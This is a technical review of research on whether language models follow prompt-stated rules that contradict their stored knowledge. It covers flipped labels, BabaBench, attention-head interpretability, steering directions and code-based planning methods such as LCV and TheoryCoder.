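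Jerry Wei and colleagues showed models examples with either correct or flipped labels, then scored their answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped labels would get a low score. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 got 90.3% right after correctly labelled examples and 22.5% after flipped ones, which means it followed the flipped labels about 77% of the time. Smaller models mostly kept giving the true labels. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a prior emerges as models get larger.

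The evidence on size is less direct than it seems, because OpenAI hadn't published the size of text-davinci-002. The largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, only fell to chance. Jerry Wei and colleagues classed that GPT-3 model as "small" because it behaved like the smaller ones, which makes the conclusion about size partly circular. PaLM is better evidence, because its versions had the same kind of training and their sizes are public. Its accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%, so it followed the flipped labels in about 69% of cases. After instruction tuning (further training on tasks written as instructions), PaLM models never did better than chance at following flipped labels.

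Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test with eight open models of 1B to 12B parameters and at most eight examples. He reports a "semantic override rate" of zero for every model, but he counts an answer as an override only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label. Those labels are always different, so the rate would be zero for any model.

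His accuracy figures are more informative. On one set of film reviews, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B got 78.5% right by the original labels after one flipped example and 37.4% after eight, so with eight examples it followed the flipped labels in 62.6% of its answers. A model of this size can therefore override the usual meaning of a label, though not reliably. The instruction-tuned version followed flipped labels less readily on four of the five tasks with two labels, which is consistent with the PaLM result.

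Krishna Kumar's results show no steady effect of size between 1B and 12B parameters. After eight examples with flipped labels on the same reviews, Gemma-3 models got 66.9% right at 1B, 81.6% at 4B and 63.0% at 12B. The 4B model gave the true label most often on four of the five two-label tasks.

### Why the tests disagree

Larger PaLM models did worse on Redefine but better on flipped labels. The disagreement therefore can't come only from using different models, and the tasks must differ in a way that changes the effect of size.

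A small model that knows very little can look good on redefinitions without following the rule, but not on flipped labels. On Redefine it can get the right answer by copying a digit from the prompt, and in the ΔP test it can head for the flag. With flipped labels, it has to recognise that a review is positive before it can call it negative. If it can't tell positive reviews from negative ones, it gets about half of the answers right by chance and shows no sign of flipping.

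The tasks also convey the rule differently. Redefine and the ΔP test state it once, while Jerry Wei and colleagues never state it and instead give 32 examples for a task with two labels. Larger models learn better from examples even when the examples don't contradict prior knowledge. When Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost much more. Larger models therefore do better on flipped labels partly because they are better at working out what the examples have in common, which doesn't help when the prompt already states the rule.

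Examples may also make it clearer that the instruction is meant seriously. "Redefine π as 462" is an odd request, and ordinary training text contains few documents that go on to use the new value. One solved question shows that the answer should use it. This would explain why a single example helped PaLM 540B so much and did nothing for PaLM 1B. Xu and colleagues' ΔP prompts included no solved examples and required the models to answer without reasoning first, the same conditions under which PaLM showed inverse scaling on Redefine.

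If this account is right, larger models have stronger priors and are also better at overriding them, and the prompt determines which has more effect. The fall in ΔP would then be real but limited to short prompts and immediate answers. ΔP might also recover in models larger than those Xu and colleagues tested, as scores did on six of the contest tasks.

### Redefinition in current models

Some newer models rarely fail the original Redefine task. Wu and Xiao (2026) ran all 1,244 questions on three current models in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*. GPT-6 Astra followed the new definition on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%.

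Wu and Xiao also asked the same questions without the redefinitions, and both GPT models gave the answer that fits the usual meaning about 98% of the time. This comparison, which the ΔP test lacks, shows that the two models have a strong prior about what the symbols mean but drop it almost completely when the prompt redefines them. A strong prior therefore doesn't have to produce semantic inertia.

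DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 63.0%, lower than the 71.5% that PaLM 1B scored in 2022. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Wei and colleagues scored PaLM by comparing the probabilities of the two options. But a recent and far more capable model can clearly still fail at a task this simple.

We can't tell from these three scores whether size itself helps or hurts. The models come from two companies and differ in their training as well as their size, and OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its two models. A fair test would need several sizes of model from one current family, with each question asked both with and without the redefinition.

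## How stored knowledge can win over a stated rule inside a model

Xu and colleagues argue that semantic inertia arises partly because plain language "entangles" what an object is like with what the rules let it do. The word "wall" in WALL IS YOU carries its ordinary associations, so the model takes in the idea of a barrier along with the rule that cancels it. They also argue that attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier parts of the prompt, can't fully suppress those associations.

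They didn't test either part inside a model. They measured only outputs: levels solved, tokens written and move probabilities. We can't tell from a negative ΔP which part of the model favoured the prior's move. Other researchers have looked inside models, mostly while the models answered one-word factual questions.

### From the prompt to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers often study, has 12 layers, and Pythia 6.9B has 32. Each layer adds two things to the list at every position:

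```
new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output
```

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head scores the tokens so far, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and collects information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, and researchers have traced much of a model's factual knowledge to it. After the last layer, the model turns the list of numbers at the final position into a score for every possible next token, with higher scores giving higher probabilities.

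If s₁ to sₙ are a head's scores for n tokens, the weight on token j is:

```
weight on token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))
```

Attention weights are computed with exponentials, which are never zero, so every token gets some weight. This may be what Xu and colleagues have in mind when they write that "soft attention" struggles with strict inhibition. But the weight can be tiny. If two tokens score 5 and 0, the second gets less than 1%. A head can also lower a word's score, so the formula doesn't rule out suppression.

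### Heads that copy and heads that suppress

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found attention heads that do suppress an answer. They gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the stored answer is Apple and the stated one is Google. On 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the stated answer above the stored one 96% of the time, and Pythia 6.9B did so about 70% of the time.

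Ortu and colleagues measured what each head contributed by converting its output directly into word scores, ignoring the rest of the model. Several heads in GPT-2's later layers copied "Google". Two heads in the last two layers supplied about 70% of the push toward "Apple" over "Google". They gave most of their attention weight to "Google" in the prompt and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention weight on "Google" by five in these two heads, the share of stored answers rose from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia raised it from 30% to 50%.

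Attention can therefore suppress an answer, but these heads suppress the one stated in the prompt. To follow WALL IS YOU, a model must instead weaken the association between walls and barriers.

The prompts also have a weakness, because a model can answer "Google" just by ending the second sentence the same way as the first, without treating the first as a redefinition. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) replaced the second sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), and the score of the stated answer fell markedly. They also found that GPT-2 small's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of its 10,000 original prompts, although the design required this for all of them. After they corrected the data, the main findings held for GPT-2 and Pythia. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the heads were much less specialised,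 and many of them pushed the model towards the stored answer.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used prompts that state a false capital and then ask for the capital, such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They switched off parts of GPT-2 XL one after another, recorded how the answer changed, and concluded that the model works in three stages:

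1. Early feed-forward layers add related information to the words in the prompt.
2. Attention carries the question to the final position.
3. Later heads bring the possible answers there. "Memory heads" bring Paris, and "context heads" bring Rome.

The conflict arises in the third stage. Jin and colleagues then removed the attention heads that worked against the source they wanted the model to use. Across eight models, removing heads to favor stored knowledge raised the average share of answers based on it from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing heads to favor the information stated in the prompt raised the average share of answers based on that information from 50.3% to 88.8%.

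They also found that when a prompt contained both a true and a false sentence about a capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. The model seemed to copy that answer from the prompt instead of recalling it. The title Baba Is You contradicts the rule WALL IS YOU in Xu and colleagues' prompt, so it could support a model's prior in the same way.

A head's role as a memory head or a context head is less fixed than Jin and colleagues thought. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) identified the four strongest memory heads in Gemma-2b using single false sentences, then tested them with false paragraphs, and two of the four switched roles. Removing one of these two raised the probability of the stated answer by 0.13 with a sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with a paragraph.

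Changes that help individually can also interfere with each other. With false paragraphs, Gemma-2b gave the stored answer a probability of 0.03. Changing the single best component raised this to 0.12 and changing the best three raised it to 0.24, but changing ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues think a head's role depends on what the earlier layers pass to it. A head identified using questions about capitals might therefore play a different role when the prompt contains a map and a list of rules.

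Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, tracked stored and stated information with a probe, a small classifier that detects whether a model's internal numbers contain a given item. They found that the two kinds of information travel through distinct sets of heads. This can be consistent with Li and colleagues' finding, despite the apparent conflict, because Zhao and colleagues followed where information goes, while Li and colleagues measured how the answer changes when someone alters a head. A head could carry mostly one kind of information and still affect both answers.

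Zhao and colleagues also found that conflicting information persists from layer to layer. If the same is true of game rules, a model given WALL IS YOU may carry both "barrier" and "player" through most of its layers.

### A setting for how much to trust the prompt

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the part of a model that determines whether it answers from the prompt or from stored knowledge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions that came with a false statement and an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely only on it. They then compared the model's activations under the two instructions.

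The difference came down largely to one direction in layer 16. A direction here is a fixed pattern u across the list of numbers h, and the amount of that pattern in the list works like a dial. Minder and colleagues removed the existing amount and put in a chosen amount c:

```
new h = h − (u·h)u + c·u
```

When Minder and colleagues set the direction's value, c, to 6, the model answered from the prompt, and at −6 it answered from memory. They counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer at both settings. The trained model met this standard on 83% of questions when steered by the direction alone, compared with 95% when the prompt contained the written instruction. The same direction worked on 73% of questions in the ordinary instruction-tuned model, which had no training on the task. They also found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

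Swapping the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 reversed the choice of source, but the stated answer didn't become probable until after layer 24. The model seems to select a source first and retrieve the answer later. If the same happens in Baba Is You, the prior could override the stated rule well before the model begins to favour a particular move.

In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) compared how strongly a model must be pushed to rely on the prompt or on its memory. They built a steering direction from 7,642 examples by comparing sentences that were relevant to a question with irrelevant ones, then added it to three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Pushing a model towards the prompt took a strength of 3, while pushing it back towards memory took a strength of 30. Before the push towards memory, the models almost never gave the true answer when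 a confident false sentence contradicted it. Afterwards, Gemma2-2B gave the true answer up to 66% of the time on one set of questions, and the smallest model up to 25%.

We would expect the opposite asymmetry if priors were generally hard to override. However, Farahani and colleagues told the models to copy the answer from the prompt whenever it appeared there, so a push towards memory also had to overcome that instruction. "Easier" refers to the strength of the push, not how often it worked. They report 34% for Gemma both as the share of copied answers after the push and as the share of recalled answers before it, so the success rate for copying is unclear.

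Stronger priors don't seem to make models much less likely to follow the prompt on simple questions. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of the five models followed a single contradictory statement in 94% to 100% of cases, whether or not they were confident of the stored fact. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025), however, summarises earlier work as showing that models keep to facts they are confident about and defer to the prompt on unfamiliar ones. On that view, walls should be a hard case because training text mentions them so often. But even the less favourable results are not close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 13% on Tier 2, so something about the game must make it harder than a question about a capital city.

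### From one-word answers to plans

In most of these experiments, the stated answer is a word in the prompt that an attention head can copy. In Baba Is You, the prompt mentions RIGHT only in a list with the three other moves, so the model can't find the correct move just by copying. Under WALL IS YOU, it has to work out that the keys move the wall, find the wall on the map and compare its position with the flag's. A head that retrieves YOU correctly supplies only part of what the model needs.

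Minder and colleagues found that models generally did better on arithmetic questions when the prompt stated the final answer, such as that (5+1)/2 equals 7, than when it stated that 5+1 equals 8 and left the model to divide by 2. They leave open how well their direction works when the stated information is only one step in a longer chain of reasoning.

A single setting that balances the prompt against stored knowledge is also too crude for the game, where a model has to recall what STOP and PUSH mean while setting aside what it knows about walls. Shifting the balance entirely towards the prompt could weaken both kinds of knowledge.

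Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning*, studied problems in which a model must combine a counterfactual premise with what it already knows. An invented example is "If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, which river would be nearby?" The model has to accept the new location and then recall that the Tiber runs through Rome. If it ignores the new location, it answers "the Seine". They found that models often relied only on stored knowledge, even in synthetic problems. Simple fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples, had limited success in teaching the skill and often damaged the stored knowledge. In Baba Is You, a model could safely forget that walls block movement, since the rules decide that, but it would fail many levels if it forgot what STOP means.

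Longer outputs give stored knowledge more chances to take effect. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) tracked how stored knowledge and the prompt interact over longer outputs, using two directions instead of one. The internal pattern linked to chain of thought lay close to the direction for the prompt, so written reasoning may shift a model towards what the prompt states. Steering may be less effective for longer outputs, though. In *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which covers conflicts in code generation, steering improved on a random baseline by at most 12.6%.

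Kharlapenko and colleagues' noise experiment is still the closest thing to internal evidence from a planning task. It suggests that a word's usual meaning can interfere with a plan, but it doesn't show whether attention failed to suppress that meaning.

### When the model names the rule and still gets the move wrong

*Three Regimes* describes two ways a model can lose stated information while it writes an answer. Attention heads can fail to retain it, or feed-forward layers can add so much stored knowledge that they overwrite it. Either could explain the runs in which o1-preview had clearly read the rule, since it named WALL IS YOU in its reasoning, but then treated the wall as a barrier.

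The evidence from o1-preview is thin, however. Xu and colleagues print none of these runs and don't explain how much of the model's reasoning they could read. OpenAI hid the full reasoning and showed users only a summary. Even a complete record wouldn't prove how the model reached its answer, because what a model writes isn't always what determined its answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both reasoned longer in Tier 2 than in Tier 1. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens for each way of answering.

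| Model and type of answer | Tier 1 tokens | Tier 2 tokens | Tier 2 levels solved (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, moves | 1,240 | 3,310 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, code | 2,520 | 2,870 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, moves | 1,430 | 2,070 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, code | 1,270 | 1,650 | 14 |

Xu and colleagues interpret the extra reasoning as the effort of overriding a prior, though harder levels could also explain it. In the Gemini example they print, the model rechecks the rules and confirms that WALL IS STOP is absent. But more reasoning didn't mean more success, since both models solved more Tier 2 levels with code while reasoning less. We don't know whether the models reasoned longest on the levels they solved or on the ones they failed.

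The same problem appears in logic puzzles. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) tested 11 models that wrote out their reasoning. The models averaged 72% on problems whose premises agreed with common knowledge and 58% when the premises contradicted it.

Models trained to reason at length can also replace the problem in the prompt with one they know. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, call this "reasoning rigidity". They altered well-known maths problems and puzzles so that the usual method gives a wrong answer, and found models overriding conditions that the prompt stated clearly. They sort the failures into three types:

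- Interpretation Overload: the model considers so many readings of the problem that it drops the plain one.
- Input Distrust: the model suspects that the prompt contains an error.
- Partial Instruction Attention: the model uses only some of the conditions.

Input Distrust would be easy to miss in BabaBench. A model might treat WALL IS YOU as a mistake for WALL IS STOP and plan a detour that would work under the second rule. Its final answer would look the same as if it had forgotten the stated rule, so a reader could tell the two errors apart only from the model's reasoning.

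Written reasoning can also make an early error persist. If a model wrongly writes "I control Baba", attention heads that copy from earlier text would reinforce the mistake, and the prior would have overridden the stated rule hundreds of tokens before the first move.

### An experiment on a small board

To find out where the prior wins, an experimenter needs a task simple enough that planning can't be the obstacle, and an open model whose internal numbers anyone can read and change. This board has only two rows, so there is just one way around the wall:

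```
. . .
b w f
```

The rules BABA IS YOU and FLAG IS WIN always apply. With WALL IS STOP, the first move must be UP. With WALL IS PASS, which the prompt defines as letting other objects move through, the shortest solution starts with RIGHT. Baba could also go around the wall in that case, so the prompt should ask for the shortest solution. As with the earlier control levels, the prompt should also define the other rule words and leave out the game's title. A second pair of prompts should call the wall a "dax". Rotated and mirrored copies of the board would make each direction the right answer equally often.

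Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B would make a good pair to compare, because they are the same size but their average ΔP values had opposite signs. The useful cases are those where a model answers that Baba can enter the wall's square and outputs RIGHT for DAX IS PASS, but outputs UP for WALL IS PASS.

The experimenter would train a probe on the dax boards to detect whether each layer of the model represents the middle object as blocking. Before using the probe to study the failures, they would check that it also works on wall boards that the model solves. They would then change one part of the model at a time and see whether its answer changes from UP to RIGHT.

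| Where the prior wins | What the probe finds for WALL IS PASS | Change that should correct the move |
|---|---|---|
| The model never applies PASS to the wall | "Blocks" in every layer | More attention from the wall's position to the word PASS |
| Later layers restore the usual meaning | "Passable" at first, then "blocks" | Weaker feed-forward output in those later layers |
| The model doesn't use the rule when it picks a move | "Passable" in every layer | Numbers from the dax run, copied into the final position |

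The changes matter more than the probe, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Each change also needs a check on the WALL IS STOP board, where the answer should remain UP. If the answer becomes RIGHT there too, the change has only made the model ignore walls or favour that direction.

If Xu and colleagues are right that the name "wall" brings the idea of a barrier with it, then replacing the activations at that word in an early layer with those for "dax" should correct the model's move. If the move stays wrong, the problem probably starts somewhere else.

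A quicker first test would be to set Minder and colleagues' direction towards the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B and run both wall boards. If the model's answer changes from UP to RIGHT on the WALL IS PASS board and stays at UP on the WALL IS STOP board, semantic inertia probably shares some mechanisms with ordinary conflicts between a prompt and stored facts.

To study cases like o1-preview's, the experimenter could use a larger board that needs several moves and start the model's reasoning with "Baba can walk through the wall." Running the probe after every token would show whether the "passable" signal fades as the text grows or lasts until the move that contradicts it.

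## Whether code or training on contradictory rules removes the failure

Xu and colleagues propose a method called LCV to counter semantic inertia. The model first gets extra training on boards that appear under contradictory rules. It then writes the level's rules as a program, and a search program chooses the moves. LCV solved 34 of the 45 Tier 2 levels, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 6 by writing out moves. The training, the code and the search could all have contributed to the higher score.

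### Five formats for the rules

Xu and colleagues compared five formats to find out whether code itself helps. One is PDDL, the planning language from the tests with renamed actions. The figures are percentages of levels solved.

| Format | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 62.2 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Rule table | 75.6 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| PDDL | 71.1 | 26.7 | 18.0 |
| Code, no extra training | 71.1 | 31.1 | 28.0 |
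| LCV | 93.3 | 75.6 | 62.0 |

They conclude that the deciding factor is executability, meaning that the model has to write something a computer can run. In their view, a model given a description can read the rule correctly and still fall back on its prior, but writing a working program forces it to resolve the contradiction in the code.

The first four rows don't support this. A rule table can't be executed, yet Gemini solved 18 Tier 2 levels with the table and 14 with code. Over all three tiers, it solved 62 of 140 levels with the table and 60 with code. The 95% interval for the table's lead in Tier 2 is about −11 to 27 points, so the two formats may be equally good. The table's 27-point lead over plain language is much better supported, with an interval of about 8 to 43 points.

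The "plain language" scores presumably come from the same prompt as the direct scores in the main table, since the two sets match. That prompt lists the rules as phrases such as WALL IS STOP rather than ordinary prose. Rearranging a few phrases into a table apparently tripled the Tier 2 score. But Xu and colleagues don't print the table or PDDL prompts, and either may have added information. If the table explained what SAFE and PASS mean, for example, the gain could come from those definitions.

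The case for executability therefore depends on the LCV row. According to the caption, the whole comparison used Gemini 3 Pro, but the LCV figures match those of the specially trained Qwen2.5-7B in the main table. The row therefore differs from the others in model and training as well as format, and perhaps also in how a program finds the moves. Without extra training, the same Qwen model also had to write code a computer could run, and it solved 5 Tier 2 levels, so executability can't explain the rise from 5 levels to 34.

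### Priors about code

Xu and colleagues also argue that code removes the usual associations of symbols. Their evidence is that the preference gap rose with model size when the prompt stated the rule in code style. But models have priors about code too, as the test with swapped Python functions showed.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how strong these priors are with PLSemanticsBench, a benchmark that uses a small C-like language. The prompt contains the language's grammar, formal rules for what every symbol does, and a program. The model has to work out the final value of each variable.

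They tested the same programs in three versions. The first uses ordinary symbols. The second swaps the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` subtracts, `*` divides, `<` means "greater than" and `==` means "not equal". The third replaces the operators and keywords with letters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that models have rarely seen. These versions correspond to the ordinary, contradictory and invented names that BabaBench would need to isolate the effect of a prior.

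The table covers five of the eleven models, all of them reasoning models, and shows the percentage of short, human-written programs each one got right. DS-Qwen 32B is a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Ordinary symbols | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Qwen 32B | 95 | 77 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 98 | 86 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 |
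| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 |

Thimmaiah and colleagues report in their abstract that changed rules and more complex programs caused drops of as much as 40 to 60 points, but some models lost far more. QwQ-32B lost 12 points when the symbols were unfamiliar and 91 when familiar symbols had the wrong meanings. Losing the help of familiar symbols therefore explains little of the 91-point drop. This result from code is stronger evidence of a misleading prior than anything in BabaBench.

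Most of the models could read the rules, even with the swapped meanings. They matched formal rules to English descriptions almost perfectly in a preliminary multiple-choice test. Written reasoning didn't help them apply the swapped meanings, however. It raised Qwen2.5 32B's score from 33% to 69% with ordinary symbols, but with swapped symbols the score went from 4% to 3%.

Some models' scores depended heavily on the notation of the rules. The table uses "small-step" rules, which break each calculation into tiny steps. When Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the same swapped meanings in a coarser notation called K, QwQ-32B's score rose from 7% to 71%. Changing the layout of the same rules also had a large effect in the case of Gemini's rule table.

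The swap doesn't seem to affect Gemini 2.5 Pro in this table, but it lowered the model's score on harder programs. On machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, the model scored 69% with ordinary symbols, 47% with unfamiliar ones and 39% with swapped ones.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an easier task in the same language: deciding whether a program would run or break a rule, and naming any rule it broke. On short programs, the median drop was 19 points with swapped symbols and 32 with unfamiliar ones. In the earlier results, swapped symbols had caused the larger drop.

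The choice of errors probably explains the reversal. Marinov and colleagues planted five kinds of error, such as a `break` outside a loop or an undeclared variable. Only division by zero involves a symbol whose meaning the swap changes. A model that ignored the swap would fail mainly on the division errors, which appear in a sixth of the programs, and so lose about 17 points. The three strongest models lost 18 to 27 points, so the smaller drop is compatible with models ignoring the new meanings almost entirely.

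In both studies the model has to predict what code does. LCV is easier for the model, which only writes the program and leaves a computer to run it. Python's symbols also keep their usual meanings, so the model can follow its priors about code while it describes a world in which walls are harmless. The two studies more closely resemble the code-style preference-gap test, in which the model read a rule in code and chose the move itself. They suggest that writing a rule in code style doesn't generally remove priors, and that any benefit depends on whether the code's symbols behave as usual.

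### How LCV produces a move

LCV has a training stage and a playing stage:

1. Xu and colleagues collect about 600 paired training samples from BabaBench. In a pair, the same board appears under two contradictory rules, such as WALL IS STOP and WALL IS PASS, and each version comes with a correct program.
2. They train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write the correct program for each board and set of rules. The training leaves the model's original parameters alone and adjusts a small set of added ones, a technique called LoRA.
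3. Given a new level, the trained model writes a program once, without testing or repairing it. The program contains `next_state`, the transition function, and `check_win`.
4. A search program uses `next_state` to try out moves. It keeps a queue of boards it has reached, takes the most promising one, tries all four moves from it and adds any new boards to the queue. It stops when `check_win` reports a win or when it has expanded 2,000 boards.
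5. If a move changes the active rules, the model writes a new program. The system keeps old programs for reuse, which avoided about 85% of these rewrites.

A board is promising if something the player controls is close to something that wins. The search measures this distance h in rows and columns:

```
h = |x_you − x_win| + |y_you − y_win|
```

If no rule makes anything WIN, or if obstacles or hazards are in force, the search can instead use the distance to the nearest word block, which leads it towards rules it might change. The published algorithm also adds the number of moves made so far, which favours short solutions.

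The middle row of the small board from the first section is `. b w f .`. Under WALL IS YOU, a correct program treats `w` as the player, so the distance to the flag is 1. The search tries RIGHT, the distance falls to 0, and `check_win` reports a win.

The language model never chooses a move in this process, so its prior can affect the result only through the program. If the model wrongly writes that the player controls `b` and that `w` blocks the way, the search will return Baba's detour and the level will fail. Xu and colleagues likewise write that no search budget can make up for a wrong program. A correct program can also fail if the search runs out of boards, but they don't report how often that happened.

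### What the paired training rewards

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct output a low probability. For one pair, the loss is:

```
L = −ln P(c₁ | v, r₁) − λ · ln P(c₂ | v, r₂)
```

Here v is the board, r₁ is the familiar rule and c₁ its program, and r₂ is the contradictory rule and c₂ its program. Xu and colleagues set λ to 2, so a mistake on the contradictory rule counts twice as much as one on the familiar rule.

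To see what this rewards, suppose that c₁ and c₂ are the only programs the model considers. A model that ignores the rule has only the board to go on, and the board is the same in both cases. It must therefore give c₁ the same probability p both times, which leaves 1 − p for c₂:

```
L(p)  = −ln p − 2 · ln(1 − p)
L′(p) = −1/p + 2/(1 − p) = 0   when p = 1/3
L(1/3) = ln 3 + 2 · ln 1.5 ≈ 1.91
```

Without reading the rule, a model can get its loss no lower than about 1.91 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), which it does by giving the familiar program a probability of 1/3 and the contradictory one 2/3. A model that reads the rule can reach zero loss.

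| Model | P(c₁) under the familiar rule | P(c₂) under the contradictory rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rule and follows its prior | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.71 |
| Ignores the rule and guesses as well as possible | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.91 |
| Reads the rule | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pairs therefore do what Xu and colleagues want, since no strategy based on the board alone can bring the loss below 1.91.

Their account of why this works is less accurate. They write that gradients based only on the visual prior "oscillate and cancel". A gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in a parameter, and training moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose that a parameter z makes c₁ more likely whatever the rule is, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The two terms of the loss then contribute:

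```
familiar rule:        −(1 − p)
contradictory rule:   +2p
sum:                  3p − 1
```

The contributions cancel only when p is 1/3. A model with a strong prior might start at 0.9, where they sum to 1.7 and push it strongly away from the familiar program. Training therefore first moves a model that ignores the rule towards the best guess in the table, where the gradients cancel.

For a parameter that favours whichever program fits the rule, the two contributions to the gradient are −(1 − p) and −2p, which have the same sign and add up to −4/3 when p is 1/3. Once guessing from the board stops helping, the model can still lower its loss by reading the rule, so the conclusion holds even though the gradients don't always cancel during training.

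None of this requires a special loss, because ordinary training on the same two examples gives the same formula with λ = 1. A model that ignores the rule would then do best by giving each program a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1.39 nats. To do better, it has to read the rule, because the same board appears under both rules. Xu and colleagues' claim that ordinary training lets a model ignore the rule text is therefore true only if the training examples lack such contradictions, and they don't specify which examples they used for ordinary training.

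### What the training changed

Xu and colleagues tested LCV with ordinary and with paired training. Their main table gives the number of levels solved and the retention for each method, including TheoryCoder, which repairs its program after the program fails.

| Method | Tier 1 (of 45) | Tier 2 (of 45) | Tier 3 (of 50) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, code, no extra training | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.83 |
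| LCV, ordinary training | 40 | 27 | 24 | 0.68 |
| LCV, paired training | 42 | 34 | 31 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, code, no extra training | 28 | 24 | 21 | 0.86 |
| TheoryCoder, one attempt at the program | 11 | 6 | 4 | 0.55 |
| TheoryCoder, with feedback | 28 | 24 | 26 | 0.86 |

Training seems to have helped the 7B model mainly by teaching it to write working programs, rather than by weakening its priors. Ordinary training raised its success rate by 76 points in Tier 1, where rules and priors agree, and by 49 points in Tier 2.

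Xu and colleagues conclude the opposite, that training mainly improves the ability to inhibit priors. They compare LCV with Gemini's code scores of 71.1% and 31.1%, and on that comparison the trained model gains more in Tier 2 than in Tier 1. But LCV and Gemini are different models, and the pattern reverses when LCV is compared with the untrained Qwen model instead.

The comparison between ordinary and paired training is more informative about priors. Paired training solved 2 more levels than ordinary training in Tier 1 and 7 more in each of the other tiers. We would expect this pattern if pairing helps the model follow contradictory rules, although ordinary training had left only 5 Tier 1 levels unsolved.

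The size of the gain is uncertain. In Tier 2 it is 16 points, with a 95% interval of about −4 to 33. Pooling Tiers 2 and 3 gives 15 points, with an interval of about 1 to 28, so some benefit is likely. The cause is also uncertain. If both versions trained on the same examples, the gain comes from giving the contradictory rules double weight. If the ordinary version saw few contradictory rules, the gain shows that such examples help, which would be less surprising.

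### Feedback instead of special training

*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) introduced TheoryCoder, which uses GPT-4o without special training. The system first makes up to ten random moves, and GPT-4o writes a Python transition function from the results and a description of the game. A search program then uses that function to find moves. If the game doesn't behave as the function predicted, GPT-4o receives the mismatch and revises the code.

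Ahmed and colleagues also gave the system general concepts written by hand, such as forming or breaking a rule. A planner uses these concepts to divide a level into smaller goals.

In its developers' own test, TheoryCoder solved all 13 levels from an open-source version of Baba Is You with only seven calls to GPT-4o. Four of those calls were for a level in which the player pushes rocks into goop. GPT-4o first wrote that the rocks disappear but left out that the goop disappears too, and it corrected this after feedback. The final program also worked without changes on all 40 levels of *Baba Is AI*, a simpler version of the game.

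Ahmed and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1 to plan the moves itself, with up to six attempts per level. It failed 5 of the 13 levels, and still failed 4 when given the correct transition function and an outline of a winning plan. Since o1 already had the rules in code and a plan to follow in those 4 levels, the obstacle was probably working out the individual moves. A search program removes that obstacle whether or not prior knowledge is involved.

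Search has the same advantage in Connect Four. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a language model wrote the game's rules as a program, and a search program used them to play against the same language model choosing its own moves. The search program won 29 games to 1. Connect Four's rules don't contradict what the model already knows, so a higher score after adding code and search isn't evidence that semantic inertia caused the earlier failures.

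On BabaBench, feedback raised TheoryCoder's score from 11 levels to 28 in Tier 1, where rules match priors, and from 6 to 24 in Tier 2, where they don't. Xu and colleagues had suggested that revising a program from feedback might go wrong when priors are strong, because a model could reject a correct but counterintuitive rule. The scores don't show this, since the number of solved levels grew fourfold in Tier 2 and only about two and a half times in Tier 1. This makes sense, because a program that treats a passable wall as solid will predict the wrong board as soon as the player walks into the wall.

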